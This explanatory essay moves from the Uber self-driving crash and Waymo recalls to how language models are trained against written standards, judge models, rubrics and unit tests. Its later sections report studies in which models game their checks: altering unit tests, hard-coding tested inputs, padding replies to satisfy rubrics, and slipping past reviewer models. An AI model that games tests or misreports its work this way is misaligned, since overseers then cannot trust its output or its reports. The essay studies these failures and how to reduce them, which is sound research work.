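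The software also mispredicted her path when it had kept some of her earlier positions. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the label had stayed the same for 0.3 seconds, but the software still predicted that she would travel along the lane to the car's left. The goal seems to have outweighed this short history. At 1.5 seconds, the software classified her as a stationary object at the edge of the car's lane and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. It detected an emergency only at 1.2 seconds, when she was already in the car's path.

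A person walking beside a bicycle is clearly a pedestrian. The label "bicycle" was also partly true, just as several labels are true of many ImageNet pictures. But the software used one label at a time, and none of the labels it chose came with an assumption about movement that fitted a person walking across a road.

The NTSB says the software never labeled her a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the design didn't allow for people who do that. Uber knew that people crossed this way and trained its operators to watch for them, partly with motorized dummies on a closed course. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

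### One second without braking

When the software recognized the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and traveling at 43 mph. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during this second, but the car gave her no warning. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

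If the car still couldn't avoid a crash within its braking limits after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

By a rough calculation, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph within Uber's limits, even without the delay. Its braking could increase only at the permitted rate, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, which was more time than it had. The police found that the car could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Immediate full braking would therefore have stopped it just in time, or made the impact much slower if the brakes took a moment to work. The car could also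 have stopped within Uber's limits if the software had predicted Herzberg's path correctly when it first labeled her a bicycle, because it was then about 50 metres away and needed about 42 to stop.

The car had Volvo's own emergency braking system. Uber's software switched this system off whenever the software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

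Volvo's system also has to recognize pedestrians and bicyclists, so sorting objects into categories doesn't alone prevent a car from braking in time. In the simulation, it began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software recognized the emergency. This suggests that Uber's delay and braking limits mattered a great deal, even after the car had lost several seconds because of the labels.

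### What the investigators blamed

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It didn't mention the labels there, and it didn't give each cause a percentage. The phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. When police tested visibility at the site, an officer driving the same car could see a pedestrian from 194 metres, nearly ten seconds away at 45 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

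The NTSB lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing causes, and traces all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager, and a few months before the crash it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB also lists Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It addresses the labels in a separate finding that Uber hadn't adequately managed the risks of its software's limitations, including the software's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path.

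This judgment seems reasonable for a test car, since Uber expected its software to make mistakes and relied on the operator to catch them. It is less useful for judging driverless cars, where the software's mistakes matter more because nobody is in the driver's seat to catch them.

The crash shows that forcing an object into one of a few categories can throw away information that the sensors have already collected. A reward based on the same labels would have the same weakness. If Uber had trained the car with a penalty for hitting anything labeled "pedestrian", the car would have received no penalty for killing Herzberg. But the crash isn't evidence about how training exploits a bad membership test, because engineers chose the rule that dropped old positions. The NTSB describes software that perceived objects and predicted their movements, and mentions no reward function.

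### Detecting obstacles without naming them

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard to reduce the force of a crash. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software labeled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The simulation doesn't show that keeping the old positions would have been enough, because Uber had made other changes too and its engineers already knew what had gone wrong.

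A car can also detect that something is in the way without first deciding what it is. The robotics researchers Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes developed a method for this in the 1980s, called an occupancy grid. The software divides the surroundings into cells and estimates the probability that each contains something solid. Suppose a cell starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and a laser reflection is four times as likely if the cell is occupied as if it is empty. Each independent reflection multiplies the odds by four, so after three reflections they are 64 to 9, or about 88%. The car can then avoid any cell above, say, 20%, whether it contains a pedestrian, a bicycle or a fallen ladder.

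Newer versions also estimate movement. In 2022 Tesla presented a neural network that uses camera images to estimate which small blocks of space around a car are occupied and how their contents are moving. Such a map would have shown Herzberg and her bicycle as a group of occupied blocks moving toward the car's lane, even when the system changed their label.

This differs from Uber's "other" label, which also covered unknown objects but assumed they would stay still. Categories are still useful, because a person at the curb and a mailbox both occupy stationary blocks, but only the person might step into the road. A drifting plastic bag also occupies space, and a car that braked hard for every bag would have the false alarms Uber was trying to avoid.

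Thin barriers cause the opposite problem, because a chain takes up little space but can block a whole driveway. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the driverless taxi company Waymo reported 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. They happened between December 2022 and December 2024, and none caused an injury. Waymo attributes them to how its software detected or responded to the barriers, so they may not all have been failures of detection.

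### Empty lanes that are closed

A clearer failure to recognize a category led to a recall of 3,871 Waymo vehicles, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, cars failed to recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo's explanation for the Bay Area incidents, which is not a finding by the regulator, is that the software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

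An occupancy map would not have solved this problem, because the gap between two cones is empty and a car can fit through it. The lane is closed because a road authority decided to close it, and the cones and signs only mark that decision. Similarly, a camera can't detect whether someone is a licensed nurse, which has to be checked in a register. Waymo's remedy included both better software for recognizing construction zones and better ways to identify planned ones.

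The new software also slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, before the category is certain. Uber's software, by contrast, predicted Herzberg's path from its current label for her, even while that label was changing several times a second.

Recognition alone wouldn't have fixed some of Waymo's other problems. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross, then slow down without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for school buses but drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing or their stop arms were still out. Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that NHTSA opened an investigation because cars kept passing stopped school buses after the software update.

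The construction zone remedy didn't end those incidents either. Every driverless Waymo car had the new software by June 29, but on November 5 three of them entered an active closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Nobody was hurt. California then barred Waymo's cars from its freeways starting November 11, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

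Two more recalls followed within days (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One was again about closed freeway lanes. The other was about cars that didn't stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). An officer's signal can close a lane that has no cones, signs or obstacles in it.

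## Harmful replies and correct programs: written standards in language model training

Nobody has the authority to settle which chatbot replies are harmful in the way that a road authority can settle whether a lane is closed. The companies that train language models therefore write their own standards, and people or other models apply them to each reply. For some tasks, such as programming, the companies can instead use tests that a program either passes or fails, so nobody has to interpret a word like "harmful".

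### From a principle to a number

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave several models a request from a parent with only a high school diploma who plans to homeschool their children. The parent wants a science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change but still prepares the children for college. One OpenAI model answered with a detailed outline that left out both topics (reply A). Reply B, invented here for comparison, includes both topics and explains that college courses will assume knowledge of them.

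Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, trains a model on a list of written principles called a constitution. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the steps:

1. Developers train a model to be as helpful as possible and give it requests that may lead to harmful replies.
2. A copy of the model criticizes each reply in light of a principle picked at random, and the original model revises the reply. They repeat this several times with new principles.
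3. Developers train a new model on the revised replies, along with some ordinary helpful ones.
4. The new model writes pairs of replies. A judge, which is usually another model, picks the reply in each pair that better fits a random principle.
5. Developers use these choices as the signal for reinforcement learning.

Suppose the judge has to compare replies A and B under a principle that favors whichever is more helpful to the user. Reply A gives the parent what they asked for, but reply B does more to prepare the children for college, so a judge could reasonably choose either. Say judges choose A 60% of the time. Developers usually train a reward model on such choices, with scores r that satisfy

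probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

A rate of 60% gives A a reward lead of about 0.41 over B. The training rule from the drawer example multiplies each outcome's frequency by e^(r/β), so with a β of 0.1, this lead multiplies the ratio of A to B by about 58. A model that initially gave the two replies equally often would end up giving A 98% of the time, even though the judges were almost evenly split.

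A rubric divides the standard into separate criteria with weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula. A reply earns the weight of each desirable criterion it meets and each undesirable one it avoids. The reward is this sum divided by the total weight. Suppose the rubric gives 5 points for covering the main sciences, 3 for preparing the children for college and 2 for not lecturing the parent. Reply A earns 1 if the judge thinks it prepares the children for college and 0.7 otherwise. Reply B earns 0.8 if the judge considers its explanation a lecture. In that case, the judge's yes-or-no decision about whether A prepares the children for college determines which reply training will favor.

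### Judges with the same document

Zhang and colleagues gave three models the full text of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, and asked whether replies complied with it. One reply was a curriculum that left out two well-established theories. OpenAI's o3 accepted it because it contained no scientific falsehoods, but Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it because the omission conflicted with the document's emphasis on factual accuracy.

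Over 5,000 replies, Claude flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude wasn't always the strictest. In another case, a user asked for the algorithm a bank uses to assess loan risk. The chatbot replied that it had no access to any bank's algorithm and gave a simplified example for teaching purposes. Claude accepted this, while o3 flagged it as financial advice that didn't mention that the chatbot isn't a licensed professional.

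The researchers designed these requests to bring two values into conflict, so judges probably agree more often about everyday requests. But He and colleagues found frequent disagreement in ordinary conversations too. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution and asked five open models to judge whether replies followed each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, the figure was over 85%. Few everyday conversations have much to do with humanity's benefit, and Constitutional AI has no explicit step for checking whether a rule applies.

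Published safety figures depend on which model judges the replies. In *BMMS* (2026), GPT-4o broke its own specification's strict rules in 22.5%, 35.0% or 42.5% of 40 test cases, depending on the judge. Judge models can also agree poorly with people. *SpecEval* (2025) reports a kappa of only 0.152 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a human annotator, though a single annotator is weak evidence.

Some judges agree closely. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), two models scored arguments on a three-point scale with a written description of each point, and they agreed 99.1% of the time about whether an argument deserved the lowest score. They may have agreed so often partly because they rarely gave that score. Two judges who each gave it to a random 1% of arguments would agree 98% of the time.

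Agreement can also be misleading. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) describes a revised software specification that models interpreted more consistently, but only because nearly all of them ignored one of its rules. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), models had to say which rules an automated checker could decide. They were right 57.7% of the time with one set of worked examples in their instructions and 75.9% with another, equally correct set. More detailed instructions sometimes reduced disagreement among the judges but moved them further from the right answer.

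### The same standard in other words

A judge may give two verdicts on the same reply because its output is partly random. To separate this from the effect of wording, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) asked 25 judges each question twice in the same words and then in different words, such as whether a statement was "accurate" instead of "factually correct". Beyond the disagreement due to randomness, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points on factual questions and by 18.1 points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Coherence was still the least stable when the researchers reduced the scale to two values, so the larger number of possible answers doesn't seem to fully explain the difference. This fits the idea that wording matters more when standards are vaguer.

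For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), Xinran Zhang wrote twelve versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used them to assess six models' replies to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. Rates varied by far the most for copyright requests, with a range of 39.6 percentage points, perhaps because it is unclear when a paraphrase of protected text does harm. They didn't vary for harassment, because the judge found no harmful replies in that category. The study doesn't show which version is the most accurate.

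A good judge should change its verdicts when the meaning of the standard changes, but not when only the wording does. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested both requirements in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, using written safety policies for AI agents. When they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, four small judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, nearly always in the expected direction. When they only rephrased the policy, and three annotators confirmed that its meaning was the same, the judges changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than when given identical text again. Between 18% and 43% of the changes after rephrasing were in clear cases, so borderline cases don't explain all of the instability. A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed no more verdicts after rephrasing than it did with identical text, which suggests that better models reduce the problem.

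Other judges' verdicts seem to depend little on the written criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical replies, but the judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one model's replies and 32.2% for another's.

### Learning to satisfy a rubric

Training tests a judge more severely than a benchmark does, because the policy learns which replies the judge will accept. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong judge. At regular intervals, they used three stronger models to check the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as satisfied.

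With the weak judge, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common mistake was to accept a reply that met only part of a criterion, for example by mentioning one of two required things. Judges also gave credit for claims that the reply only implied and for text on roughly the right topic.

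The rubric's flaws remained even with a better judge. The three stronger models compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

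Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight was on things a reply should contain, and less than 9% was on things it should avoid. A doctor can list the facts that belong in a good answer much more easily than all the ways an answer could mislead a patient. The researchers didn't test this explanation by changing the weights.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found a similar pattern. On difficult medical questions, the gap between the rubric reward and an independent measure of quality widened during training from 29% to as much as 44%. The paper proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at every training step, so that a fixed template, such as a tidy summary at the top of every answer, no longer earns a dependable reward. This makes the rubric harder to exploit, but it can't supply criteria missing from the rubric.

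### Settling a contested word in silence

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) worry more about judges that hide a choice than about inconsistent judges. They use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model settling on one of a word's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the debate through which people would normally decide. "Harmful", for example, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and they call this choice between meanings ambiguity. Even after someone has chosen emotional harm, it may be unclear how much distress is enough. They call this doubtful boundary of a single meaning vagueness.

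People settle on interpretations too, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when a model does so. A model can apply its interpretation to an enormous number of cases with little effort. Users often treat its answer as final, where they might have argued with a person. And there is usually no way to appeal. In 2023, for instance, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting sex acts used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. A yes-or-no answer about the Bible would hide that it is a borderline case.

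He and colleagues treat disagreement between judges as a fault to reduce. They increased agreement by telling all the judges to read a rule the same way, for example narrowly or broadly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues answer that reasonable people disagree about what benefits humanity, and that unanimity might be worse because it would make a moral choice look like a fact. In the homeschooling example, if all three judges preferred reply A, nothing would show that anyone had chosen between the parent's wishes and the children's preparation for college.

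This criticism seems right about contested values, but not all disagreement reflects them. Weng and colleagues' judges also changed their verdicts on clear cases when someone moved an exception to another part of the policy, and no moral view explains that. The two sources of disagreement complicate a remedy that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe, in which a model applies several paraphrases of a policy and sends any case with conflicting verdicts to the policy's writers. The writers would receive the borderline cases mixed with the judge's mistakes. They could probably tell the two apart, though this would take time, and rewrite the policy where it was unclear.

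Training also cannot avoid making a choice, since even giving replies A and B equal scores is a decision. But developers can record how a judge interpreted a word and let others challenge that interpretation. They can also reward a third reply that explains the conflict and asks the parent which matters more.

### Who decides what is safe?

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) argues that people need to deliberate about vague terms such as "safety", because a better formula won't settle what such terms mean. Its main example is Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition system. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs and got false matches, 40% of them for people of color. The ACLU concluded that the system was unsafe for police work. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence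 threshold lower than Amazon recommended for such a task.

Amazon and the ACLU both wanted the system to protect people. Amazon judged it by how it performed when customers used it as designed, while the ACLU judged it by what could happen to people who had never agreed to its settings. More precise error rates would help both sides, but they wouldn't determine which test defines "safe".

Dobbe and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't interchangeable, and the choice between them may matter a great deal. People resolve such a choice by committing to one of the reasons. Because an AI system makes commitments on behalf of many people, Dobbe and colleagues want those affected to have ways to object while developers design, train and deploy it, and want developers to redraw the system's boundaries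 in response.

Rekognition would still need a threshold however long people debated it. The argument is about who sets the threshold and how others can get it changed. Deliberation is also too slow for the thousands of replies that a judge scores during training, so it is more practical for people to deliberate about the written standard and a sample of disputed cases.

Law already works roughly like this. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule banning vehicles from a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, where a judge has to decide what the rule should cover. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that even the core depends on the rule's purpose. A working army truck that local people mount on a pedestal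 as a war memorial is certainly a vehicle, but the rule was hardly meant to keep it out.

The park rule is useful even though "vehicle" has no exact boundary, because someone has the authority to interpret it. So the vagueness of "harmful" doesn't in itself make it a bad standard for training. But He and colleagues point out that courts have support that judge models usually lack. Earlier rulings bind later ones, higher courts review decisions, legislatures amend unclear laws, and judges can strike down a law that is too vague to follow. Developers could copy some of this by keeping a collection of decided cases for the judge model to consult. They would still face a problem that park keepers mostly don't, because few visitors search for an odd machine that might escape the rule, while training reinforces any type of reply that the judge model wrongly accepts.

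### Passing the tests

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and checks for the expected output. Developers who use such tests as the reward call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward then no longer depends on a judge's wording, mood or moral views. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats this method as a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion that a computer can check.

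The test separates passing programs from failing ones exactly, but it can still miss what the developers want. Suppose they ask for a program that recognizes prime numbers and test it on 2, 7, 9, 10 and 15. A program that answers "prime" for 2 and 7 and "not prime" for everything else passes all five tests. If the input can be any 32-bit number, the tests check only five of about 4.3 billion possible inputs. More tests would expose this program, but a user who asks for a good program also wants it to be readable, reasonably fast and easy to change. Those aims are vague, and the tests don't cover them.

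*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models exploit this gap. It uses existing programming tasks, with the tests changed to contradict the written instructions. The models were told that the instructions took priority, so they could pass only by disobeying. In tasks based on real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected answer was wrong and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong answer, it passed 2.9% of the time. Some models altered the tests, and others wrote code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

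Several changes reduced these rates:

- **Stricter instructions:** On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when the instructions told it to stop and explain any faulty test. The rate for o3 fell from over 85% to 33%.
- **Hidden tests:** Rates fell almost to zero when models couldn't see the tests, but the models also did worse on the ordinary tasks.
- **A way out:** When models could flag a task for a person and stop, GPT-5's rate on software projects with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

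The 92% may overstate the problem. Under the loosest instructions, the models had to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible. Some may have guessed that the tests showed what the user wanted. *EvilGenie* (2025) also found that models gamed tests far more often when the problem was ambiguous. So an exact test doesn't remove the need for clear instructions.

More recent models still do this. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every coding model tested tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest tasks. In EvilGenie, the rate fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, though the behavior may have moved to harder problems. Measuring this behavior also takes some interpretation, because, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out, a program that passes the visible tests and fails hidden ones may just contain an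 ordinary mistake. Researchers therefore have to look at how the model wrote the program.

### Combining tests and judges

A judge can notice that a program recognizes only two primes, even if no written rule forbids it, but may miss the same trick in the next program. A unit test gives consistent results, but it will accept the trick every time. The test is clearly better for arithmetic, where there is little to interpret. An exact test of a reply to the homeschooling request could count the subjects in the curriculum, but this would miss most of what makes the reply good or bad.

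Many developers therefore combine them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that one project used exact checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open questions, which worked better than either alone. Another project used rubrics to penalize faulty steps in mathematical solutions whose final answers were right. These results support choosing the method by type of question and having a judge look for what the exact check can't detect, but they don't show that a combination can't be exploited.

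How developers combine the scores also matters. Suppose passing the tests earns 0.8 and a reviewing model's approval earns 0.2. A program that games the tests gets 0.8 even if the reviewer catches it, while an honest program with one small bug gets 0.2. If a program must satisfy both the tests and the reviewer to earn anything, gaming the tests earns a reward only when the reviewer misses it.

In Zhong and colleagues' study, language models acting as reviewers caught 86% to 89% of the gamed solutions to short problems but only 42% to 65% of those in software projects. At those rates, a gamed program in a software project would earn the full reward 35% to 58% of the time. If an honest attempt at the same task succeeds only 20% of the time, training will favor gaming. Developers could change this by also rewarding a model for correctly reporting that a task is impossible or too hard. Someone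 would then need to check the reports, because a model could otherwise earn that reward by giving up on every difficult task.
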